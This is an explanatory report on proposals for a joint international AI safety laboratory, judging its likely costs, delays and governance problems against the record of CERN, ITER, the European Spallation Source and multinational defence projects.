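# How a Joint International AI Safety Laboratory Would Probably Fail, Judged by Multinational Science Projects

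## What would a joint AI safety laboratory be, and who has proposed one?

A joint AI safety laboratory would be an international institution in which several governments pool money, staff and equipment to study the risks of advanced AI or to test companies' AI models. No such body yet exists on the scale its advocates propose. Companies test their own models, and a number of countries run an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and studies their risks (the official names vary). Some countries, including founding members Australia and Canada, also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*.

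The usual argument for a larger common effort is that safety research is a public good. Once someone publishes a method for keeping an AI system under control, everyone can use it, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shared research project partly to make up the resulting shortfall in research. The risks also cross borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a government may be unable to keep its own citizens safe from misused or uncontrolled AI unless it cooperates with others. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) argues that AI is too young for regulation to come first, and that an international research body has the best odds of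 detecting its risks.

Most advocates take a multinational science project as their model. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva funded by about two dozen states. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. The European Space Agency develops rockets, satellites and space probes for more than twenty European states.

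### What the laboratory would do

It could do any of three jobs, and the proposals mix them in different proportions.

One job for a joint laboratory would be to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen or whether it behaves differently under observation. A company can test its own models thoroughly but can rarely do the same with a competitor's. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that an international laboratory might be able to negotiate access to the leading systems, so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness in a way no single company can.

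Another job is research into making models safer. Ho and colleagues include in this the study of dangerous capabilities, training methods that reduce risky behaviour, and procedures for using a model safely, such as monitoring and accident response. This research can take years, whereas an evaluation is most useful before the company releases the model, which may leave only weeks to do it. A laboratory designed for one of these jobs could therefore be poorly suited to the other.

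The last job is to hold dangerous models in a secure place. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues would sort AI into tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk systems would need a licence under common safety standards. States would permit very high-risk systems only inside an international joint laboratory, and would prohibit anything that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures exist. A later CIGI paper takes up the laboratory by itself. Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025), in *A Joint International AI Lab*, look for precedents in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where scientists handle viruses such as Ebola, and discuss how to stop sensitive information from leaking out. They also weigh the joint laboratory against a rival idea, a national "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, artificial general intelligence,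 usually means a system that matches people at most or all intellectual work.)

### What it would need

A joint laboratory would first need computing power, and the amount would depend on its work. Training a leading model takes many times more computation than running one, so a laboratory that only tests other people's models needs far less than one that trains its own. Either way, public resources are much smaller than private ones. *Building CERN for AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives an example from early 2025. The European Union capped its computing investment in any one "AI factory", a public centre for start-ups and academics, at €400 million. That would buy about 5,000 of the best Nvidia chips of the day, when OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

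The laboratory would also need model access, meaning permission to see or use a model that somebody else owns. Access can range from sending queries and reading the answers to examining the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that make up the model. Ho and colleagues think query access is enough for developing evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, requires the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model. Companies still have reason to be wary, because a visiting researcher might copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it.

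The laboratory would also need to recruit experts, most of whom already have jobs, many at the companies whose models it would study. Ho and colleagues worry that hiring them away could make matters worse, because safety research may go best close to where the models are made and the companies need safety staff of their own. They suggest offering dual appointments or advisory posts. CFG puts more weight on pay, and on a legal form free of the hiring restrictions it sees as a serious problem at other European institutions.

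The laboratory could occupy an ordinary office if its researchers only sent queries to models on company servers. If it held model weights, it would need physical and network security against spies and thieves. CFG would have programme directors fund open research at universities and companies, following the example of ARPA, the American agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams would do the work that requires security and close contact.

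CERN and ITER both rest on treaties between governments, but Ho and colleagues say their project need not be intergovernmental and should draw on companies and civil society. CFG prefers a Joint Undertaking, a separate body that the European Union can set up for a research programme under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. CFG commissioned The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, to compare the legal options, and the comparison found a Joint Undertaking the natural fit.

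### Which proposals are for safety, and which would build frontier models

The phrase "CERN for AI" has caused some confusion. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage points out that it can describe very different projects, depending on whether the new body would absorb existing AI development or operate alongside it, the order of its steps, and who could sell the results. He was unsure whether to keep using the term. The most useful question about any proposal is whether the new body would build frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

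Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would not build frontier AI. It would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power, engineers and access to models under agreements with the companies that make them. It would publish its safety findings for everyone, while member states could own its other inventions collectively or license them cheaply, which would give states a reason to join. The paper proposes a separate "Frontier AI Collaborative" to build frontier AI and spread access to it. Ho and colleagues write that, given the trouble over model access and the scarcity of experts, it remains to be seen whether the Safety Project is the most effective way to make AI safer. Because they drew up the plan themselves, their doubt deserves more attention than it usually gets.

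CFG's institution would do both. Its first listed task is fundamental research into interpretability and reliability, followed by scaling up promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, developing applications for social problems, and working on hardware. CFG puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The money would come mainly from the Union, member countries and private partners, with some from licences and renting out spare computing capacity. A board of member representatives would keep ultimate control, advised by two independent expert boards. Safety is a real part of the plan, but CFG designed the institution to be able one day to advance the most capable AI in the world, and to improve Europe's economy and security from the first day.

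"Airbus for AI" is further from a safety laboratory. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) presents a brief by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, who want a public-private frontier laboratory with open infrastructure. The laboratory is meant for countries whose separate, publicly funded AI plans have produced little at the frontier. The precedent is Airbus, which European governments put together in the 1960s because no single European company could compete with Boeing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case, addressed to what it calls "bridge powers", and cites both CERN and Airbus.

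*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a joint laboratory to end the AI race between the two countries. Goldstein and Salib argue that because a model is software, the leader could share it with the laggard at almost no cost, and then neither would gain a decisive military advantage. But a promise to share is hard to believe, since either side could keep a better model secret. They therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investment into the result. The joint laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally. This would improve safety because, without a race, neither side would have to skimp on keeping its systems under control. The plan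 works only while the joint laboratory stays the best in the world, a condition that a laboratory for testing and research does not have to meet.

Two more proposals concern AGI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, recommends an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international project that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought argues that this would be unusually feasible for a project of its type and much less risky than an American project alone. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a stricter plan, in which a single facility would develop advanced AI and a moratorium would stop everyone else from doing so.

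| Proposal | Who would take part | Would it build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Probably the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society at first; a broad membership later | No |
| Joint laboratory under a convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) | A core group of states, eventually all | Yes, those too risky to permit elsewhere |
| CERN for AI (CFG) | EU and EEA states, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Yes, alongside research on trustworthiness |
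| Airbus for AI (Public AI) | Middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere, with private partners | Yes |
| US-China laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | The United States and China | Yes, the best in the world |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | A coalition of democracies under US leadership | Yes |

Only the first row describes a pure safety laboratory. The others would produce something of great commercial and military value, which affects what members would expect in return for their money and how willing they would be to share the results. A laboratory that trains its own models can study them without asking the companies for access, but it needs tens of billions of euros. A pure safety laboratory could be far cheaper, but it would have to negotiate with the companies for access to nearly everything it examines.

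### What governments have asked for

Governments have shown interest for some years, mostly in general terms. The United States suggested a Multilateral AI Research Institute, and Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) made the case for it. The plan was still exploratory when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has called for a CERN-like institution for AI, and CFG wrote its blueprint in response.

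The broadest appeal so far dates from September 2026, when the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Leaders of 20 countries and the Commission had signed by 21 September, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

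That is a tentative request for a regulator or an inspectorate. The statement mentions neither a laboratory nor a joint budget, but it leaves room for a laboratory, since a body that verifies claims about AI models would need somebody to test those models. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues include a joint laboratory in their proposed regime, alongside a political council, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, and a mechanism for settling disputes.

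Stanciuc reported that on 22 September the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed, and neither at that point had France. The companies with the strongest models are American, and their closest competitors are Chinese. So if only the September signatories joined the laboratory, no member government would have direct authority over most of the models it wanted to test. But the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI during his country's presidency of the G20.

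Some pressure also comes from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A joint laboratory could carry out the research part of that effort, though the employees do not propose one. Teige (2026) reported in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris in November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

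### How members pay for a joint project

The members of a joint project are the states that fund and govern it. The European Union can also be a member, as it is at ITER. The central organisation is the project's own director and staff. Much depends on what the members hand over to the central organisation.

Suppose five countries set up a joint laboratory. Germany and Norway pay cash, Canada offers time on a public supercomputer, France provides a secure building, and Japan lends twenty engineers. The cash goes into a common fund, which the central organisation controls and can spend on whatever is needed most, such as chips one year and salaries the next. Canada, France and Japan have made in-kind contributions, which means they give equipment, services, staff or computing time instead of money. The director can use the building but cannot turn it into salaries. The contributions must also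 work together at points called interfaces. For example, test software that the Japanese engineers write must run on the Canadian machine and satisfy the French site's security rules.

Governments like in-kind contributions because the money goes to their own firms and institutes and pays for skills that the country keeps. ITER's members supply most of the reactor this way. Each has a domestic agency that orders the member's share of the parts from industry and delivers them to the site in France.

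Even when members contribute cash, they still have to agree on a work-share, the division of contracts, sites and posts among them. The European Space Agency formally allocates contracts by geographical return (often called *juste retour*, French for "fair return"), which gives a member's firms orders roughly in proportion to what that member pays in. Members of an AI laboratory would bargain over which country hosts the site, whose cloud company sells the computing power, and who appoints the director.

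## Can the record of physics and space projects predict how it would perform?

Planners usually forecast a project by listing its tasks, estimating each one and adding up the results. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a set of similar past projects (the reference class), checks how they turned out, takes the typical outcome as a first estimate, and only then adjusts it for known differences.

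The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, and Kahneman later illustrated it with a failure of his own. A group he belonged to expected to finish writing a school textbook in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, had given the same estimate before recalling that some 40 per cent of comparable groups had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The group took eight years to finish the book.

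It is hard to choose which past projects to compare with a joint AI safety laboratory. There are perhaps a couple of dozen large international science projects, which are too few and too varied for good statistics. There are thousands of large projects of every kind, but most are things like roads and dams. It is safer to use the larger group to estimate the effect of being large and new, and to compare joint projects with national ones to estimate the effect of involving several governments.

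### What being large and new does to a project

Most of the base rates come from the Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten overran, and the average project cost 28 per cent more than forecast. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) describes his later collection of more than 16,000 projects, of which only 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time.

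Nuclear power stations overran their budgets by 120 per cent on average, IT projects by 73 per cent, aerospace projects by 60 per cent and solar farms by 1 per cent. The IT average is misleading, because most IT projects do tolerably well, while the 18 per cent that overran by at least half had a mean overrun of 447 per cent. Delays can be just as common. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014), in *Should We Build More Large Dams?*, found that 245 large dams on average took 44 per cent longer and cost 96 per cent more than planned.

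A delay of a year or two at a joint laboratory would not by itself show that international cooperation fails, because national science projects overrun too. In 2009 NASA planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2014, at a cost of about $5 billion. The telescope launched at the end of 2021 and cost about $9.7 billion. Europe and Canada supplied the rocket and some of the instruments, but NASA ran the project, and much of the trouble was in American parts such as the sunshield.

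The National Ignition Facility in California is an even closer comparison for ITER because it is also a fusion experiment, but one government built it. It fires 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of fuel. It opened in 2009, several years late, and cost about $3.5 billion, while an early estimate was a little over $1 billion. ITER has done worse, running nearly two decades late at several times its first cost estimate. But comparing ITER with an ordinary motorway would put too much of the blame on its members, since a single country building a fusion experiment also had long delays and large overruns.

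### What several governments add

The best evidence on whether joint projects overrun more than national ones comes from weapons, because governments buy similar aircraft, ships and missiles both alone and together. Davies, writing for the US Air University, examined 31 national and 22 joint British defence projects from 1999 to 2013. On average, the national projects finished 5 per cent over their approved cost and 22 months late, while the joint ones finished 5 per cent under and 17 months late.

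That comparison makes cooperation look somewhat better than it is, because Davies counted purchases of finished foreign equipment as joint projects, and buying an American transport plane off the shelf is much easier than designing one with three other countries. In all five joint projects that went over their approved cost, the partners developed something together. One was the A400M transport aircraft, whose cost rose by 34 per cent in four years. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, also concludes that joint programmes slip about as much as national ones once they are under way, and that technical complexity explains the slippage better than the number of governments does. Heuninckx worked for OCCAR, a European body that manages such programmes. However, the Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* cites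 a 1999 McKinsey review in which transnational projects had 30 per cent higher cost overruns and 30 per cent greater delays than comparable national ones.

Some of this disagreement may come from what people measure. An overrun is the gap between the plan and the result, so a joint project can stay on budget and still cost twice what one country would have paid to do the same thing. It can also stay on schedule after years of negotiation before the schedule began. Heuninckx finds that these early delays can be significant, as governments reconcile their requirements, secure funds and divide the work.

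### The square-root rule

A well-known rule of thumb is that if a system would cost one country C to develop, it would cost n countries roughly C × √n in total, or C ÷ √n each if they split the bill equally. A companion rule multiplies the development time by the cube root of n. Both rules are most often associated with Keith Hartley, a British defence economist.

With four partners, the total cost doubles (√4 = 2), so each country pays half of what it would have paid alone. The work takes 59 per cent longer (∛4 ≈ 1.59), so a ten-year national project becomes a sixteen-year joint one. Joining can still be a good bargain because of the saving, and it lets a country take part in a project it could never have afforded alone.

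Heuninckx traces the cost rule to a 1980 study by the American research organisation RAND, which also mentioned other possible formulas. *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by Britain's public spending auditors, the National Audit Office, contains figures that allow a more direct check. It identifies five cases in which the Ministry of Defence had estimated the development cost of both a joint and a national version.

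| Project | Partners | Estimated joint cost (national version = 100) | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The rule fits these estimates remarkably well, perhaps suspiciously so. Officials made the estimates when they approved the projects, and there are no actual costs to compare them with because nobody built the national versions. The rule was already in circulation when some of these decisions were made, so the officials may have used it, or something like it, to produce the estimates. Even if they did not, five British cases with two to four partners are very weak evidence about a laboratory with 20 members. There is no good reason to apply the rule literally so far outside its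 range, where it would predict that the laboratory would cost about 4.5 times as much as a national one and take about 2.7 times as long to set up.

The time rule has less support, partly because of Hartley's own work. In *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, Hartley and Braddon (2014) tested whether development takes longer as the number of partners rises, and found no evidence that it does. A comparison of Airbus with Boeing gave a similar result. They admit that the data were poor and the sample limited, so they could have missed a modest effect, but the 59 per cent delay that the rule predicts for four partners should have been at least partly detectable.

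Project managers say that cooperation causes some delay. The National Audit Office surveyed 36 joint programmes and found an average delay of 28 months, 11 of which project managers attributed to cooperation. They also attributed to it £145 million of a net cost overrun of £1.3 billion. (The auditors give this share as two per cent, but it is about 11 per cent on the published figures.) The auditors concluded that the Ministry allowed for the extra cost of cooperation when it joined a programme, but not for the extra time. Managers have an obvious motive to blame foreign partners for delays, so 11 months may be too high.

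My best reading of these sources would be a range and not a formula.

Cooperation among a few governments probably raises a project's total cost by tens of per cent, conceivably doubling it, and delays the project by months, though it might have been late anyway. There is no usable figure for cooperation among 20 governments.

### Is a laboratory like a weapon or a fusion reactor?

All these numbers describe the joint development of equipment, where part of the penalty comes from having to agree on a single design. A laboratory might not have this problem. The Eurofighter countries took a year to agree on how their aircraft should perform, then three more to decide which parts could use existing designs. Members of an AI laboratory may want different tests, with one worried about cyberattacks and another about how models behave in its own language, but the laboratory can run both tests instead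 of compromising on one.

The British auditors also looked at joint military research, which is closer to what a safety laboratory would do, and found better results. The Ministry spent about £40 million a year on joint research programmes and valued the technology it got back at about £200 million. That valuation was a subjective judgement by the Ministry's own experts, who had reason to be generous. Shared research facilities did less well. There were few of them, and those in operation, such as a European wind tunnel and a NATO research ship, tended to be underused. A joint laboratory would be both a research programme and a shared facility, so even within this one audit, the prediction depends on which record is used.

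The physics projects raise a different difficulty because their parts are tightly coupled, meaning that a change to one forces changes in many others. ITER is an extreme case. *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*, published by the French economics forum Les Rencontres Économiques, explains how this causes delay. Designers cut spare space and tighten tolerances to save money or improve performance. If a supplier then finds a component harder to make than expected, or delivers one that is slightly wrong, there is no slack to absorb the error. Engineers must redesign the neighbouring parts, which affects their neighbours in turn. Such surprises are certain because nobody has built a machine like this before.

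A computing cluster tolerates late or faulty parts much better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes large-scale AI as work for thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The chips are identical commercial products, and the laboratory would buy them from companies that have already supplied many other customers. If a tenth of the chips arrive late, the laboratory can start work with the rest. A large training run needs its chips to work together, so one failure can interrupt it, but the operators can replace the faulty part and resume from a saved copy. In this respect the hardware resembles Flyvbjerg's solar farms, which are also made of many identical units and hardly overrun.

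Even if the laboratory's computer were simple to assemble, the parts could take a long time to arrive. Sastry and colleagues stress that a few firms dominate several steps in making the chips and that supply cannot expand quickly. The laboratory would also need secure systems for handling other people's models and software for testing them. These would be partly custom-made, so they belong with IT projects, which occasionally go catastrophically wrong.

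A broader objection is that AI is too unlike any past technology for the comparison to help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists critics' objections to such comparisons: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can serve as a warning, and we can also learn from finding out that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why. This is a good reason to study what caused the troubles at CERN and ITER, but it doesn't justify applying their percentage overruns to a forecast for AI.

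### The case that incentives matter more than hardware

Someone who accepts all of these differences can still expect the laboratory to fail in the familiar ways. On this view, the main problem was always governments rather than magnets and vacuum vessels. Governments join a project partly for the common result and partly for jobs, contracts, skills and prestige at home, and they will want the same things from an AI laboratory.

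Hartley argues in *The Economics of Smart Defense* that joint equipment programmes lose much of the saving that should come from sharing one development bill and placing one large order. Each partner seeks the work that benefits its own industry, and the partners duplicate one another's management. This can happen even when every official and company is doing its job for its own country.

The engine for the A400M transport aircraft was difficult to build, but the decision to give it to an inexperienced group was political. Tom Enders, then head of Airbus, said that the industry would have preferred a Canadian supplier with experience of large turboprop engines, but conceded the work to a European consortium that had never built one together. "We tried to develop an engine by committee," he said, in remarks the Atlantic Council quotes, and he put the cost to taxpayers in the billions.

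Eurofighter shows the same pressures across a whole programme. *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (Matthews and Al-Saadi) describes a supply chain under political and institutional constraints, in which the partner nations put their own sovereignty first. The National Audit Office (2011) called the programme's arrangements "complex and inefficient" and noted that contractors from each nation had copied them by forming their own consortia.

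Buying standard chips would not by itself protect an AI laboratory from governments' fights over contracts, but it is unclear how badly those fights would hurt it. Governments fight harder when more is at stake, and a laboratory that only tests models would have far fewer contracts to award than a fighter programme or a frontier AI developer. Hardware that is easy to replace also limits the damage from a bad political decision. If a member insists on supplying a poor data centre, the laboratory can lose some money and rent computing power elsewhere, whereas a faulty reactor section from an ITER member may hold up the whole project while engineers repair it.

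ITER's recent history suggests that its hardware and membership do not determine how well it performs. Les Rencontres Économiques reports that before 2023 the project was completing about 60 per cent of its scheduled work, measured by value, and that it has since completed slightly more than scheduled. Part of that improvement may reflect the slower schedule ITER drew up in 2024. But the value of the work done in 2025 was also more than double that of any year before 2023, which is harder to attribute to the new schedule. The reactor was still tightly coupled, and its members still had national industries to look after. The account attributes most of the improvement to better management of interfaces and spare margins.

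### A test for each failure

The record is therefore best applied one failure at a time. For each failure, the questions are what caused it in the original project, whether that cause would be present in an AI laboratory, and, if so, whether it could do as much harm there.

A reactor component that arrives slightly the wrong shape holds up the parts around it because the machine is unique and leaves no room for error. A laboratory running standard chips would mostly avoid this problem. But it could repeat what happened with the missile system for the Common New Generation Frigate. Britain, France and Italy had the system built through a joint company that was set up specially for the project and had no commercial logic of its own, and the company's weakness delayed the system by 19 months. That kind of delay isn't specific to missiles. Governments that wanted a balanced share of an AI laboratory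 could create an equally weak organisation to run it.

The record of physics and space projects can show which of their failures would carry over to an AI laboratory, but not the ways it could fail that have no precedent in those projects. For example, the laboratory might need companies' permission to examine their AI models, a problem CERN has never had in studying protons.

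## What goes wrong when members contribute goods and services instead of money?

The founders of a joint laboratory would have to decide early whether members should contribute money or goods and services. ITER's members contribute mostly in kind, on a larger scale than in any other science project, so ITER is the best case for studying the effects.

### How ITER gets its parts

ITER's seven members signed their agreement in 2006 and divided the work of building the reactor among themselves. The European Union, as host, took on about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and the other six took on about 9 per cent each. The members supply over 90 per cent of the hardware in kind. They also pay some cash for things like the central organisation's staff and assembling the reactor.

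The central organisation in France first specifies each part, either by providing complete drawings or by stating only what the part must do and leaving the design to the member. It then signs a "procurement arrangement" with the member's domestic agency. This arrangement fixes the technical requirements, the delivery dates and the credit the member will earn. The agency (Fusion for Energy in Barcelona for the European Union, an office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the United States) chooses a manufacturer, signs the contract and pays in its own currency. The member receives its credit as the work passes agreed milestones. The finished part then goes to France, where the central organisation's contractors install it.

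The manufacturer therefore works for the domestic agency. The central organisation answers to the French nuclear regulator for the safety of the whole reactor, but it has no contract with the firms that make most of the reactor.

ITER credits members' contributions in its own unit of account, which equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices. The members agreed on the value of each package in advance, and the credit does not change with the actual cost. If a set of magnets carries a credit of 100 units, a member that gets them made for 80 keeps the difference, and one that has to spend 150 still earns 100. The system works well for checking whether each member has done its share, but it cannot reveal what the reactor costs because members need not report what they spend. In 2018 the US Department of Energy extrapolated from American costs and put the total at $65 billion, close to three times the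 central organisation's own figure.

### Components that several members make

ITER's members split up some components instead of taking one each, because several of them wanted experience with the same advanced technologies.

The members split the work most widely on the superconducting cable for the toroidal field magnets, the 18 D-shaped coils that surround the reactor chamber. Six of the seven members made some of it. Japan did a quarter of the work; Europe, South Korea and Russia did a fifth each; and China and the United States shared the rest. The cable needed about 100,000 kilometres of niobium-tin wire, and manufacturers had to raise world production from about 15 tonnes a year to about 100.

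This mostly went well despite the number of producers. They sent samples of their conductor to the same test facility, SULTAN in Switzerland, which ran them under conditions like those inside the reactor. The tests caught a fault in the conductor for another magnet, the central solenoid, before anyone wound a full-sized coil from it. Japan supplied that conductor and the United States the coils. Around 2010 the first samples, each a few metres long, lost performance as operators repeatedly switched the current on and off. Engineers changed the way the strands twist around one another, and the new version held up.

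There was no such cheap test for the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. Welders must join its nine sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes, into a ring. Europe was to make seven sectors and South Korea two, but South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016 because the European work was running late. Even the sectors South Korea makes contain other members' work, because India makes the shielding blocks that fill the space between the vessel's double walls, and Russia and South Korea make the ports, the openings through which heating and instruments reach the fuel.

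### The defects of 2022

By 2022 three sectors had arrived in France, all from Korea. That November ITER announced defects in two kinds of component. Welding in the factory had distorted the edges where each sector has to meet its neighbours, which was a problem because the automatic tools that join the sectors need an even gap. The thermal shields, silver-coated panels that stop heat from reaching the magnets, had cracks in some of their cooling pipes. Chlorine left over from the silver plating had collected near the welds and corroded metal that was already under stress.

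The French regulator had refused in January to let ITER start welding the sectors together, partly because of their shape. In May engineers nevertheless lowered the first sector into the reactor pit, already joined to its thermal shield and two magnet coils. In July 2023 they lifted the assembly of more than 1,000 tonnes back out and took it apart for repair.

The division of work between countries explains rather little of how these defects arose. One manufacturer, Hyundai, had made all three sectors for one domestic agency, and there was no European sector on site for them to be incompatible with. Thick steel distorts under welding in any country, and engineers have known for decades that chlorine cracks stainless steel. A national project with a single supplier could easily have had both problems.

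ITER's procurement system more plausibly made the defects harder to stop before they reached France. A domestic agency earns credit by delivering. Reworking a distorted sector in the factory would have taken the Korean side time and money and earned no extra credit. The central organisation had the strongest reason to insist on the right shape, since it had to do the welding, but it could not give the manufacturer orders. This is an inference from the rules, not evidence that anybody in South Korea cut corners. Splitting the sectors between Europe and South Korea also had an advantage, because South Korea could take over two of Europe's sectors in 2016 only because it already had a factory making them.

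### Why a member refuses a change that would help everyone

ITER's fixed credits cause the clearest harm when a design has to change. Suppose moving a pipe in one member's component would cost that member 20 units but save the other six members a total of 60 by letting them use simpler parts. The project would gain 40 overall. But the first member's credit stays the same whether or not it moves the pipe, so it refuses because it would lose 20.

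A common fund can solve this. If the central organisation pays the member 20 to cover the cost of moving the pipe, the member moves it and the project is 40 better off. Which members gain depends on how much each pays into the fund. The table below assumes that members contribute in ITER's proportions (five elevenths from the European Union, one eleventh from each of the others), that the member with the pipe is one of the smaller contributors, and that the others save 10 each.

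| | Member that moves the pipe | European Union | Each of the other five | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The member pays for the change itself | −20 | +10 | +10 | +40 |
| The fund pays it 20 | −1.8 | +0.9 | +8.2 | +40 |
| The fund pays it 22 | 0 | 0 | +8 | +40 |

A payment of 20 still leaves the member slightly worse off, because the member also paid into the fund. A payment of 22 leaves nobody worse off, but the European Union only breaks even, which may be one reason large contributors are unenthusiastic about common funds.

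The members could in principle do without a fund and bargain over each change, but this would be hard. The six who stand to save 60 could offer the seventh 25, and all would come out ahead. Ronald Coase made famous the argument that people who can bargain freely should find any deal that benefits all of them, but he also stressed that bargaining takes time, effort and money. Here, each of the six would rather the other five paid, and some would need their parliament's approval to send money to a foreign agency. Nobody knows for certain that the saving will be 60, and a complex machine needs a great many such changes, so the members would have to repeat this negotiation over and over.

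Fixed credits can also reward a harmful change. A member might save 20 by making its part slightly thicker than planned, but cost its neighbours 60 by taking up space they need. The member keeps the 20 unless the central organisation notices and objects.

A common fund also has weaknesses. The member with the pipe knows its costs better than anyone else, so it can claim that the change will cost 50 when it will cost 20. The project should still pay, because 50 is less than 60, and the member keeps the extra 30. Somebody also needs the authority to settle the price, which ITER's early directors lacked. In 2015, eight years after the project formally began, ITER's council agreed to a reserve fund that could pay domestic agencies for design changes.

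### Two projects that relied on it less

The European Spallation Source in Lund, Sweden, fires protons at a tungsten target to release neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. It has 13 member countries, and more than a third of its construction budget comes as in-kind contributions. In the accelerator, protons leave a source built in Catania, Italy, and pass through sections from France, Spain and Italy before they reach the superconducting part. Some of the cavities for that part came from Italy and others from Britain, and both went to France for assembly into larger modules before being sent to Lund.

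A delay at one institute can therefore leave another with nothing to do. Under a rule like ITER's, each contribution has an agreed value, and the contributor pays any extra cost. But the hosts, Sweden and Denmark, cover nearly half of the construction cost, mostly in cash, so the central organisation can buy a lot itself.

In 2021 the facility adopted a new baseline that put the start of its scientific programme in 2027, about four years later than originally planned. Some in-kind deliveries were late, but the pandemic had also closed workshops and kept installation teams at home. The whole delay therefore can't be attributed to in-kind contributions, and there is no good way to estimate their share.

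CERN's members mostly contribute cash, but for the Large Hadron Collider it also accepted equipment from non-member countries, including the United States and Japan. Fermilab, an American government laboratory, assembled sets of magnets called inner triplets, which squeeze the beams just before they collide. Some of the magnets came from Fermilab and the rest from KEK, a Japanese laboratory. On 27 March 2007, CERN was testing one of the triplets under pressure in the tunnel when the supports holding a magnet in place broke, though nobody was hurt.

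The magnets' supports were too weak. The magnets themselves were sound, although people sometimes describe this as a failure of American magnets. Under pressure, the helium system pushes harder on one end of the assembly than on the other. Fermilab's designers had left that force out of their calculations, and four design reviews had missed it too. Fermilab's director, Pier Oddone, wrote that the laboratory was "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces". Engineers had to reinforce all eight triplets, which added some months of work to a schedule that was already slipping.

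In-kind supply may have contributed to the mistake, because the force depends on how the triplet sits in the tunnel, and the people who designed the supports were on a different continent from the people who would install them. But the calculation was elementary, and a team at CERN could have got it wrong too. Central control does not guarantee quality, since the collider's worst accident, in September 2008, came from work that CERN itself had managed. A faulty electrical joint between two magnets burned through, the escaping helium wrecked a stretch of the machine, and repairs took more than a year.

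### Why governments still prefer to pay this way

Given these problems, it may seem odd that governments insist on contributing in kind. They have good reasons for it.

Members that contribute goods keep the money at home and also gain skills. South Korea, India and China all wanted their own fusion industries, and they could not have learned to make superconducting magnets or vacuum vessels by sending money to France.

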